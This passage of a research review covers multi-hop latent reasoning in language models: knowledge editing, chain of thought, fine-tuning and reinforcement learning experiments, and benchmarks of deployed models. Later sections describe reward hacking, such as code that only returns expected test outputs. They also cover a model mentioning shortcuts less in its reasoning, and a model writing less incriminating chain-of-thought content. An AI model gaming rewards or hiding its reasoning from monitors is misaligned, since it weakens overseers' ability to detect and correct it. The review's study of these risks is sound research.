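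If this account is right, an edit should work when the changed fact is the first hop and fail when it is the second. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, an editing method from the same family as MEMIT. The edited model answered 64 percent of two-hop questions correctly when the edit changed the first fact, but only 3 percent when it changed the second. Before any edits, the model had answered 51 percent of the first set and 42 percent of the second correctly.

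Zhang and Chen had pointed out that a model might complete both hops and still give the old answer because an edit missed one copy of the fact. The difference between 64 and 3 percent is strong evidence that this happens. A direct link between the two ends of a chain would survive an edit to either hop, so it can't easily explain the difference. The two sets contain different questions, though, and direct links may be more common in one. Still, some of the failures that Ju and colleagues counted as shortcuts were probably incomplete edits. The neurons they zeroed may also have included the deeper copy of the old fact, which would explain why erasure removed old answers more often than it produced new ones.

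Zhang and colleagues' own method, IFMET, edits each fact twice. The first edit changes the shallow layers with a direct prompt, such as "The capital city of Spain is". The second changes deeper layers with a prompt that doesn't name Spain, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The table shows GPT-J's results on 3,000 multi-hop questions, first for all of them and then for those in which the edited fact comes late in the chain.

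| Method | New answer, all (%) | Old answer, all (%) | New answer, late edits (%) | Old answer, late edits (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PMET | 11.2 | 30.0 | 6.5 | 41.9 |
| PMET with chain of thought | 17.0 | 29.4 | 11.9 | 43.2 |
| IFMET | 23.0 | 23.1 | 33.4 | 24.3 |
| IFMET with chain of thought | 31.0 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.3 |

IFMET increased correct answers fivefold for late edits, but the model still gave the old answer to about a quarter of these questions. Both the depth of the edit and the wording of the prompt mattered. On a smaller set of questions, accuracy was 15.9 percent with PMET and 28.4 percent with IFMET. It fell to 17.7 percent when the researchers edited the deeper layers with a direct prompt, and to 15.1 percent when they edited the shallow layers with the two-hop prompt. They built the two-hop prompts from the benchmark's facts, so some test questions may have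 resembled the prompts used for editing.

IFMET is far more practical than erasure because it needs one extra prompt for each fact rather than one for each chain, but someone still has to know which facts are out of date.

Later methods also aim to make edits reach the second hop, but in different ways. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes Redundant Editing, which writes the same fact into several layers between the 5th and the 20th. To answer which country the world's tallest building is in, a model must retrieve the building's name in an earlier layer than its location, and the extra copies make this order more likely. *ACE* (2025) targets individual neurons, because it finds that the bridge entity activates particular neurons in the deeper layers, which then supply the second fact.

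*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) argues that direct weight edits limit a model's ability to combine facts because they treat each fact as an isolated key-value pair. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites evidence that many edits are superficial, producing the target output without changing the underlying knowledge. It also lists the use of edited facts in later reasoning as an open challenge. Judging by the evidence from editing, Ju and colleagues' second premise is still correct.

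### Writing the bridge entity down

With a chain of thought, the model doesn't need a second copy of the fact in its deeper layers. Suppose it writes "Pablo Picasso is a citizen of Spain" before it answers. "Spain" is then part of the model's input and passes through the network from the first layer, just as it would in the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The model doesn't have to turn an internal state that predicts "Spain" into one that works as an input. The shallow layers can look up the capital, and an ordinary edit is enough to make them return "Hartford".

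Training on written steps is easier too. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that next-token training corrects each step of a chain of thought separately. If the model must answer directly, training can correct only the final answer, and the correction is the same whether the model combined two facts or recalled a stored answer.

However, GPT-J gained little from writing its steps. In the table above, adding a chain of thought to PMET raised correct answers from 11.2 to 17.0 percent but barely changed the share of old answers. GPT-J is a small model from 2021, and it may have written poor steps or ignored them. Newer models use written steps much better. All four models that Balesni and colleagues tested did well on two-hop questions about invented people when they could write down the intermediate name.

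Even when a chain of thought works, it gives the model another route to the answer without removing the shortcut. The model can still use the shortcut when it answers directly or partway through a written solution. For example, a model that writes "Twitter's chief executive, an American, said on Monday" has answered a two-hop question about the executive's nationality without writing the name that links the two facts. A developer could ask the model to write out every such step, but the model would first have to recognise that it was answering a question that needs steps.

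Some editing methods leave the model's weights unchanged. *CaKE* (2025) describes MeLLo, which keeps new facts in a separate memory and prompts the model to split a question into sub-questions. Without that memory, the model can still use any shortcut stored in its weights.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

Balesni and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can teach an already trained model to combine facts without writing out its reasoning. They invented 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in the city of Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

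The training data contained all the single facts. For 450 of the chains, it also contained the two-hop question, answered both directly and with written steps, so that the models could practise combining facts. The other 243 two-hop questions were held out for testing. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set had 68,580 examples. This split resembles Karmim and colleagues' exposed and held-out groups, but the models here (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) had already learned from ordinary text.

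All four models learned the single facts almost perfectly, but their direct answers to the held-out two-hop questions were no better than chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues also compared the prediction error on the right answers with the error on random answers from other questions. The two errors were nearly the same throughout training, so the models had not begun to favour the right city.

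One possible reason is that the models stored the two facts in the wrong order, with the second fact in earlier layers than the first. If storage were random, the order would be right about half the time, and we would expect about 50 percent accuracy. To control the order, Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the first facts using only layers 0 to 12, then on the second facts using only layers 12 to 24, and finally on two-hop questions using all layers. Its direct answers were still no better than chance. This agrees with the IFMET result that editing deeper layers with a direct prompt achieves little. Both experiments put the second fact in the deeper layers, but only as the answer to a question that named its subject.

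Balesni and colleagues also added a second training objective that rewarded the model for representing the spouse's name at layer 10. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

They suggest the cause is the mismatch between output and input that Lin, Chen and Xu addressed with the identity bridge. The internal state that makes "Hay" a likely answer may not work as a starting point for finding where Hay was born.

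#### One invented fact and one real one

The models did better when pretraining had supplied one of the facts. Balesni and colleagues made 17 datasets of about 20 facts each. Each fact linked an invented person to something real, for example by stating that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, then asked questions such as who created Nadia's favourite language. The model could answer only by combining the new fact with one it had learned in pretraining.

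The model knew more than 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20 percent of the two-hop questions directly. If it could succeed only where it knew both facts, it combined them a little less than a third of the time:

0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65) ≈ 0.31

No document could have linked Nadia to Scala's creator, so Balesni and colleagues conclude that the model must have composed the facts. That seems right overall, but a few questions may have been easier to guess. In another example, the same invented woman was born in Finland, and her surname, Virtanen, is common there.

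Balesni and colleagues say they can't explain why one real fact makes such a difference, but experiments on small models trained from scratch suggest a reason. Ye and colleagues found that these models could use a fact as the first hop without having practiced combining it with others, but could use it as the second only if they had seen it used that way in training. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, the invented fact always came first and the real fact second. Pretraining text had probably used facts about Scala in many contexts, some without naming the language. If this is the reason, models should fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one, which Balesni and colleagues did not test.

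This result supports Ju and colleagues in one respect, because pretraining seems to have given the real facts a property that fine-tuning did not give the invented ones. But the fine-tuning data may have been too limited. Each invented spouse appeared in two single facts and at most one combined fact, while Wang and colleagues' models learned to combine facts soonest when there were 18 combined facts for every single fact. Wording may also matter, since Zhang, Li and Wu had much more success with the same model when the text only implied each fact, although they asked a different kind of question. So the failure on Russ and Hay shows that one reasonable way of fine-tuning does not work, but a better one might.

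#### Related facts in one document

Llama 3 8B could also answer some of the held-out questions when Balesni and colleagues put both facts of a chain in the same training document. They call this successful composition, but they suggest that it happens because Russ becomes directly predictive of Showing when the two names appear together. That would be the kind of shortcut Ju and colleagues describe, created by fine-tuning. The researchers could have tested for this by changing Hay's birthplace afterwards and checking whether the answer about Russ changed.

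The model also answered some questions correctly without fine-tuning when the prompt listed both facts among ten unrelated chains. Stored links can't explain this, because the facts were invented. Attention can reach both facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to retrieve either from its weights.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

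Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for the second view. They compared the pass@k of models before and after reinforcement learning. An invented case with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent, and the trained model solves A in 90 percent and B never. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

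1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. With one attempt the averages are 6 percent for the original model and 45 percent for the trained one. With 128 attempts they are about 96 and 50 percent. The trained model is far more reliable, but it can solve fewer problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images, with several Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models caught up or overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems with 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least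 once in 256 attempts, fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so the researchers read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. Of the 25 school word problems that the original model solved, but less than 5 percent of the time, 24 had at least one valid solution. The original models also gave a high probability to the trained models' solutions, as we would expect if training had only made existing solutions more common. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the long solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its original version at every number of attempts.

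On the other side, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that long enough reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that the original model could not solve even with many attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this question with a task that could not have been in the pretraining text. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". For example, one function removes adjacent duplicate letters and another can repeat a string three times, so applying them in that order turns "aab" into "ababab".

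Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function separately. The researchers then hid the definitions and trained the model with reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions, rewarding it only for the correct final string. They tested it on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this second stage. Accuracy rose from 5 to about 30 percent on combinations of three functions, and from 1 to 15 percent on combinations of four.

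Both the training method and the practice problems affected the results. A model that practised only single functions by reinforcement learning reached about 90 percent on those but stayed below 25 percent on pairs and near zero on anything longer. Another model practised pairs by rejection fine-tuning, which trained it on its own successful solutions. It got 15 percent of pairs right, compared with 64 percent for reinforcement learning, and never more than 2.6 percent of triples.

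The gain went beyond reliability. On combinations of five functions, the trained model's lead over the original grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On single functions and pairs, which the original model could often solve with enough attempts, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the earlier tests used problems the original models could already solve, so reinforcement learning was unlikely to teach anything new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's results with small arithmetic models support this, since reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the practice problems went beyond what pretraining had covered.

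The change in the model's mistakes is the result most relevant to shortcuts. Before reinforcement learning on pairs, the model ignored the combination in more than half of its answers on combinations of three functions, for example by working out one function and leaving out the others. Afterwards it never did this, and its most common mistake was applying a single function wrongly.

### Practice at combining

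Most later experiments indicate that a model has to practise combining skills, but the results conflict on whether reinforcement learning can produce the first successes. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69 percent on each, but in almost all cases failed on problems that required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that transfer works better in the other direction, since training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

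*Select and Improve* describes its result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' work, because its models learned longer combinations only if supervised training had already included short ones. The difference may come from how often a model succeeds at the start, since Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve some pairs. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which also used string functions, a model trained with reinforcement learning on combinations of four stayed below 3 percent accuracy. When the model first had supervised practice on combinations, it reached about 40 percent, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50. With only the functions that keep a string's length, it reached 48 percent after supervised practice and 61 percent after reinforcement learning. Models that skipped the supervised practice did worse even with twice as many training tokens.

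*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the idea to existing problems by joining two of them, so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. Rewarding a correct final answer then also rewards solving the first problem indirectly, because a model that skips it will usually get the second wrong. The table shows accuracy on chains of three problems, averaged over eight attempts, after reinforcement learning on either single problems or chains of two.

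| Model size (billion parameters) | Trained on single problems (%) | Trained on chains of two (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40.3 | 69.4 |
| 8 | 46.4 | 73.7 |
| 14 | 70.1 | 80.4 |
| 30 | 58.5 | 78.4 |

Part of this gain may come from familiarity with the format of joined problems, but the models also improved on standard tests.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked more closely at which combinations a model learns. They used Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised and used arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. They learned balanced expressions before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on expressions with the nesting on the right. So a model can learn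 to combine steps in general and still have trouble with particular structures.

The ability can also carry over to another task. Yuan and colleagues trained a model on the basic skills of Countdown and then on combinations of string functions. It solved 35 percent of Countdown problems with three numbers, compared with about 17 percent without the string training. A model trained on the string combinations but not on the basic Countdown skills failed completely. The model therefore had to learn the basic skills during pretraining or earlier fine-tuning, but not every combination of them.

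Abdulsalam and colleagues reproduced the main result of their letter-replacement study with Qwen3-4B, an existing model, on the task of simplifying logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model found, within 16 attempts, valid condensed solutions that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. It could also apply the new steps to different variables and to one pattern that training had never required.

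These results make the second premise much weaker for written reasoning than for edits. Models that practiced on pairs learned to handle longer combinations, and nobody had to list the shortcuts to remove. There is less evidence for factual questions, but *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* found that reinforcement learning on fictional facts improved answers about real ones. These experiments do not show that reinforcement learning repairs latent reasoning, because the models wrote out their solutions. A model could learn to write its steps more reliably and still use a stored link when it answers without writing them out.

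### Shortcuts that post-training creates

Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the reward, including an invalid method. Abdulsalam and colleagues worked out when this happens in GRPO, the method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a group has G attempts, of which n succeed. A particular kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. When the reward depends only on success, training changes the likelihood of that step in proportion to

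k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

This is the share of successful attempts that contain the step minus the share of failed attempts that do. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in two of the successes and five of the failures, the result is 2/8 − 5/8 = −0.375, and the step becomes less common. This is why their models learned few invalid shortcuts.

The same formula gives the opposite result when a flaw in the scoring lets an invalid step succeed. If the step appears in six successes and one failure, the result is 6/8 − 1/8 = 0.625, and training makes the step more common. For instance, a model rewarded for code that passes three known tests could write a program that only returns the three expected outputs. Every such program counts as a success, so comparing successes with failures does not discourage it.

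Pretraining data alone cannot prevent a shortcut that exploits a reward the developer writes later. A model pretrained only on careful reasoning would probably try the exploit less often at first, but once an attempt succeeds, training can make the exploit more common. Developers can address this in post-training with better tests or a reward that also checks the intermediate steps. Such a reward reduced structural errors in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's arithmetic models.

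Checking the steps in a model's reasoning is risky if it only penalises the model for admitting to a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning. The penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, but this doesn't show that it took fewer of them.

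## What deployed models do on multi-hop questions

Developers of commercial models combine very large corpora with several kinds of later training, and publish little about either. Outsiders can still ask the finished model a multi-hop question and accept only an immediate answer, with no written steps. Balesni and colleagues warn that such a test can mislead in two ways. A model may succeed through memorised answers or shortcuts, or it may fail because the experiment is too unlike the way developers train large models. When the questions use real facts, misleading success is the bigger danger, so the test's reliability depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose.

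### Countries and years as bridges

Yang and colleagues designed the SOCRATES test set in 2024 to leave as few shortcuts as possible. Besides dropping questions whose first and last entities shared a document, they chose relations for which the answer is hard to guess, and removed cases where part of the question was enough to answer it. They then scored each model only on questions for which it knew both single facts:

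latent composability = eligible questions answered correctly / all eligible questions

Without this restriction, a model could score badly just because it had never learned one of the facts.

The best models of 2024 composed the facts needed for 80 percent of the eligible questions when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5 percent when it was a year. These scores are now out of date, but both used the same filter and scoring rule. The gap therefore suggests that a model can have the ability to compose facts through one kind of bridge entity and almost entirely lack it for another.

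One possible reason is the training text. Writers often mention a country indirectly and then add a fact about it, as in "she returned to her homeland and settled in the capital". They rarely write "in the year of her birth" and then name that year's Nobel laureate. Ye and colleagues' small models could use a fact as the second hop only if they had been trained on it in that position, and ordinary text probably contains many more such examples for countries than for years. There are also only about 200 countries, so each one appears in a lot of text.

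The other explanations have less to do with exposure. The digits of a year also appear in prices, page counts and street addresses, so the first hop may produce a less distinct internal state when the answer is a year. Names may also help with countries, since a surname such as Virtanen suggests Finland, which a model could use without looking up where the person was born. A name is a much weaker clue to a birth year. Yang and colleagues' checks for guessing should catch some of these cases, but probably not all.

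Separating these explanations would require counting how often each fact appears as a second hop in the training text and comparing facts of the same type, such as the laureates of famous and obscure years. SOCRATES does not include these counts, so the link to exposure is a plausible guess.

### Chains of unrelated facts

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published results on questions that join facts so unrelated that hardly any document would connect them. Greenblatt relied on the facts being unrelated and did not search a corpus for documents that contain both. One question was which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon.

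Each chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an age at death, an atomic number or the number of representatives a US state sends to Congress. The next hop uses that number to identify an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Longer chains go on to the state's motto or flower, or the winner's birthday.

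Greenblatt took several precautions against guessing and memorisation:

- Each template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent. The same holds for the intermediate values.
- Each hop needs a real lookup. Greenblatt avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", which text so often attaches to Andrew Johnson that it works almost like another name for him.
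- No chain uses the same type of template twice, which rules out questions that lead back to where they began.
- Any text before the answer makes the response wrong.

The questions seem sound, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7 percent of the single hops correctly, and 96.8 percent of the full chains when it could reason in writing.

Greenblatt also tried adding filler to the prompt, in the form of a count from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers carry no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute before it responds.

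| Model | Two hops (%) | Two hops with filler (%) | Three hops (%) | Three hops with filler (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7 percent of two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of three-hop questions correctly. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are slightly less certain because users cannot turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, and estimated a slightly less than 10 percent chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores.

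Most of these bridges are numbers, which the best models of 2024 could rarely use as bridges in SOCRATES. The two tests use different questions and scoring rules, so the difference between 5 and 60 percent doesn't measure how much models have improved. But a model that could still almost never use a number as a bridge could not have scored 60 percent here.

The drop from two hops to three is also about what we would expect if each join between facts succeeded independently 60 percent of the time. A two-hop question requires one join and a three-hop question requires two, so accuracy on three hops should be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent, close to Gemini's 34. The same calculation predicts about 22 percent for four hops, but Gemini was near chance, so something else seems to limit accuracy on longer chains.

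### Adding facts and chaining them

Another of Greenblatt's tests separates retrieving several facts from using one to find the next. The easier version asks for the sum of two numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The model can look up both numbers independently. The harder version asks which element's atomic number equals a sum of this kind, which adds a final lookup that depends on the sum.

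Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0 percent of the sums right but only 36.0 percent of the element names. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent of the sums and 7.3 percent of the names. These models can easily name an element from its atomic number when the question states the number. They have trouble when they must compute the number internally, as the layer-location account from the small experiments would predict. Wang and colleagues' small transformers showed a similar contrast between comparing facts and chaining them.

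### GPT-6 Astra

Published tests of newer models use different questions from Greenblatt's, so they extend those results only loosely. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, reports the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks without written reasoning. On 1,000 n-hop lookup questions, with chains of up to ten hops, GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent and Astra scored 100 percent. The interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens.

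The post doesn't define n-hop lookup. If the facts are in the prompt, as the name suggests, the task resembles one in which Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each hop. The model answered all two-hop and three-hop problems correctly and more than 75 percent of four-hop problems when the prompt repeated the problem. Looking facts up in a prompt is easier than retrieving them from the weights.

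Some evidence suggests that Astra also improved on stored facts. In an informal comparison, Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 24 newly written prompts at least 20 times. For one prompt, the models had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30 percent of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube instead of naming it, Astra scored 70 percent and Sol zero. When the prompt also identified the Danube only as the longest river flowing through Einstein's birthplace, Astra fell to 20 percent. With so few prompts, the exact figures matter less than the pattern. Astra could handle about two more hops than Sol, but both got worse as the chain grew.

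By late 2026 the best models could chain several facts without writing anything down, but not reliably when the chain was long or the facts were obscure. Some other tasks that need many dependent steps remained hard. Without written reasoning, Astra solved only 31 percent of the sudoku puzzles and 15 percent of the KenKen number puzzles.

### Why large models do better

These scores are far higher than those of models in controlled experiments. Karmim and colleagues' small models composed about 1 percent of facts about held-out people, and Allen-Zhu's best 8-billion-parameter models answered only half of the simplest two-hop questions correctly when given the facts. Researchers have several possible explanations for the difference, each with some evidence.

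Scale probably accounts for part of the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets a question wrong when it can do each hop separately. On four tasks, the gap shrank from 72 percent for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39 percent for the 405-billion-parameter version. For OLMo 2, it shrank from 74 percent at 1 billion parameters to 49 percent at 32 billion. The gains diminished with size, though, and Llama's instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Size alone would therefore be a poor explanation for a jump like the one to Astra.

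Richer data is another possible explanation, because a larger corpus shows each fact in more contexts and gives models more practice using it as a second hop. If so, models should do better with well-known facts. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 percent on Greenblatt's full set of two-hop questions and 52 percent on a subset about more familiar facts. But Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60 to 53 percent. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that this is because the subset left out questions about award winners, which Gemini is unusually good at recalling.

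Developers have also been adding worked reasoning to pretraining, as Allen-Zhu recommends, but it is unclear whether this helps latent reasoning. In Karmim and colleagues' experiments, adding sentences that spelled out the bridge entity barely helped on its own when the model had to answer directly. Reinforcement learning might help too, but in most of the experiments that support it, the models could write out their steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 49 percent for GPT-4o and 18 percent for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. But o4-mini could use up to 2,000 reasoning tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate an effect on latent reasoning.

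Astra may also have a different architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that it uses recurrent depth, another name for the looping that helped small networks compose facts. Looping could explain longer chains without any change in the training data. But the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka treats the architecture as a rumour and questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning.

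Nobody outside the companies can tell which of these explanations is right, because new models usually change in size, corpus and later training all at once, and developers do not publish the corpora or, in most cases, the sizes. Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. This is hard to explain if better data brings steady progress. It might reflect a difference in size, but Anthropic has not published the parameter counts needed to check. Without the corpora, outsiders also cannot test whether models fail more often on facts that seldom appear as a second hop, which is the most important check of Ju and colleagues' claim. OLMo 2 is better suited to this test because its training text is open and it still has a large gap.

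### Whether a right answer passes through the bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the bridge entity inside models as they answered. They used 18 tasks, such as going from a film to its director to the director's birth year, or from an English word to its antonym to the antonym's Spanish translation. Each prompt gave ten input-output examples, then a new input. Most of the analysis concerns the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, on questions where it could do both hops and also got the combined answer right.

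Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to rank the words each layer would predict, and scored the bridge entity by its reciprocal rank:

score = 1 / position in the list

A score of 1 means the bridge entity comes first, and a score of 0.1 means it comes tenth. For 82 percent of the questions, the highest score across all layers was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model usually showed either a clear trace of the bridge or almost none. For example, the antonym was clearly readable before the Spanish word appeared. In the film questions, the director was not detectable before the birth year appeared, even though the model answered correctly.

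A readable bridge also predicted success only weakly, accounting for about 22 percent of the variation in accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22). The model could therefore do well by either route, so a high score on a two-hop test does not prove that it took two hops.

The model's learned representations predicted the route much better. For some tasks, one simple mapping takes the input's representation close to the answer's, much as a single shift in some word-embedding systems turns countries into their capitals. The better such a mapping fitted a task, the weaker the trace of the bridge (r² = 0.65). Four other models, with up to 13 billion parameters, gave similar results. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model composes when pretraining has not left it with a good direct representation of the task. They add that developers may prefer models that store the basic relations and combine them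 as needed. The findings give some support to Ju and colleagues' first premise, although the study did not vary the training data.

A direct route could be a single mapping that serves many films rather than a stored pair of names, but it would have the same weakness when a fact changes. If an edit gave *Cape Fear* a different director, a model that went straight from the film to the year should still give the old year. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not test edits of this kind.

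Two features of the design may make direct routes look more common than they are in ordinary use. The prompts left out the relations, so they included a film title and a year but didn't mention a director. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this to avoid pushing the model towards composition, but people's questions usually name both hops. The logit lens can also miss a bridge that the model represents in another form. A second decoding method and an experiment that intervened on the model's internal states gave similar results, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

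A trace of the bridge entity also doesn't prove that a model composed the two facts. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies of larger language models in which the bridge entity was correct after the first hop but the higher layers often failed to use it. Outside researchers can't look for such a trace in Gemini or Astra, so the case that these models compose depends on the design of the questions. Greenblatt's questions provide strong evidence, because a link between Tesla and radon is hard to explain except through the number 86.

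### The cost to oversight

Better latent composition has so far counted as a gain, but some safety researchers see a drawback. Balesni and colleagues point out that people can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought, but that this is reliable only if the model needs to write its reasoning down. If models could not combine even two facts without writing out the steps, a plan complicated enough to cause serious harm would probably have to appear in the text. But they found that models can sometimes do this, so there is no guarantee that such a plan would be visible.

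The concern has since become more practical. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task must take people before a model fails it half the time when answering without writing out its reasoning first. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. For Astra it was between 8 minutes and an hour, and the post also cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

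The figure for Astra is rough because the model had nearly perfect scores on so many of the benchmarks that its limit was hard to locate. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed a score of zero on all of them, which cut the central estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. One commenter objected that nothing in the data justified the zeros, and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

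OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank in Washington, told Fortune that using recurrent depth was "potentially reckless". He noted that reading chains of thought had been one of the few ways to find out what happened when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

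Allen-Zhu responds to this worry in a remark on the two-hop results, arguing that latent and written reasoning are independent, so a model can improve at both. If the model takes two hops in each written step instead of one, a chain of thought of the same length can cover twice as many hops.

This means latent reasoning need not replace written reasoning, but it leaves open how much of the reasoning a reader would still see. A chain of ten facts has nine bridge entities. A model that takes one hop per step writes down all nine, while a model that takes two hops per step writes down only four. The second model may solve harder problems, and what it writes may be honest, but it omits five of the nine intermediate results, and on a two-hop question it would write only the answer.

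Multi-hop scores also don't directly measure whether a model can plan something harmful without writing it out, which is what overseers need to know. Greenblatt thinks the facts needed for sabotage are probably more closely associated with each other than Tesla's age and the periodic table are, so a model might fail these tests and still make such plans. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing oversight itself, by giving agents realistic tasks while another model reads their chains of thought and tries to catch misbehaviour.

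How much information readers lose also depends on what the model would have done otherwise. A model that answers from a stored association shows no steps, so replacing that shortcut with latent composition hides nothing that was visible before. Readers lose information only where the model used to work out the answer in writing and no longer has to.
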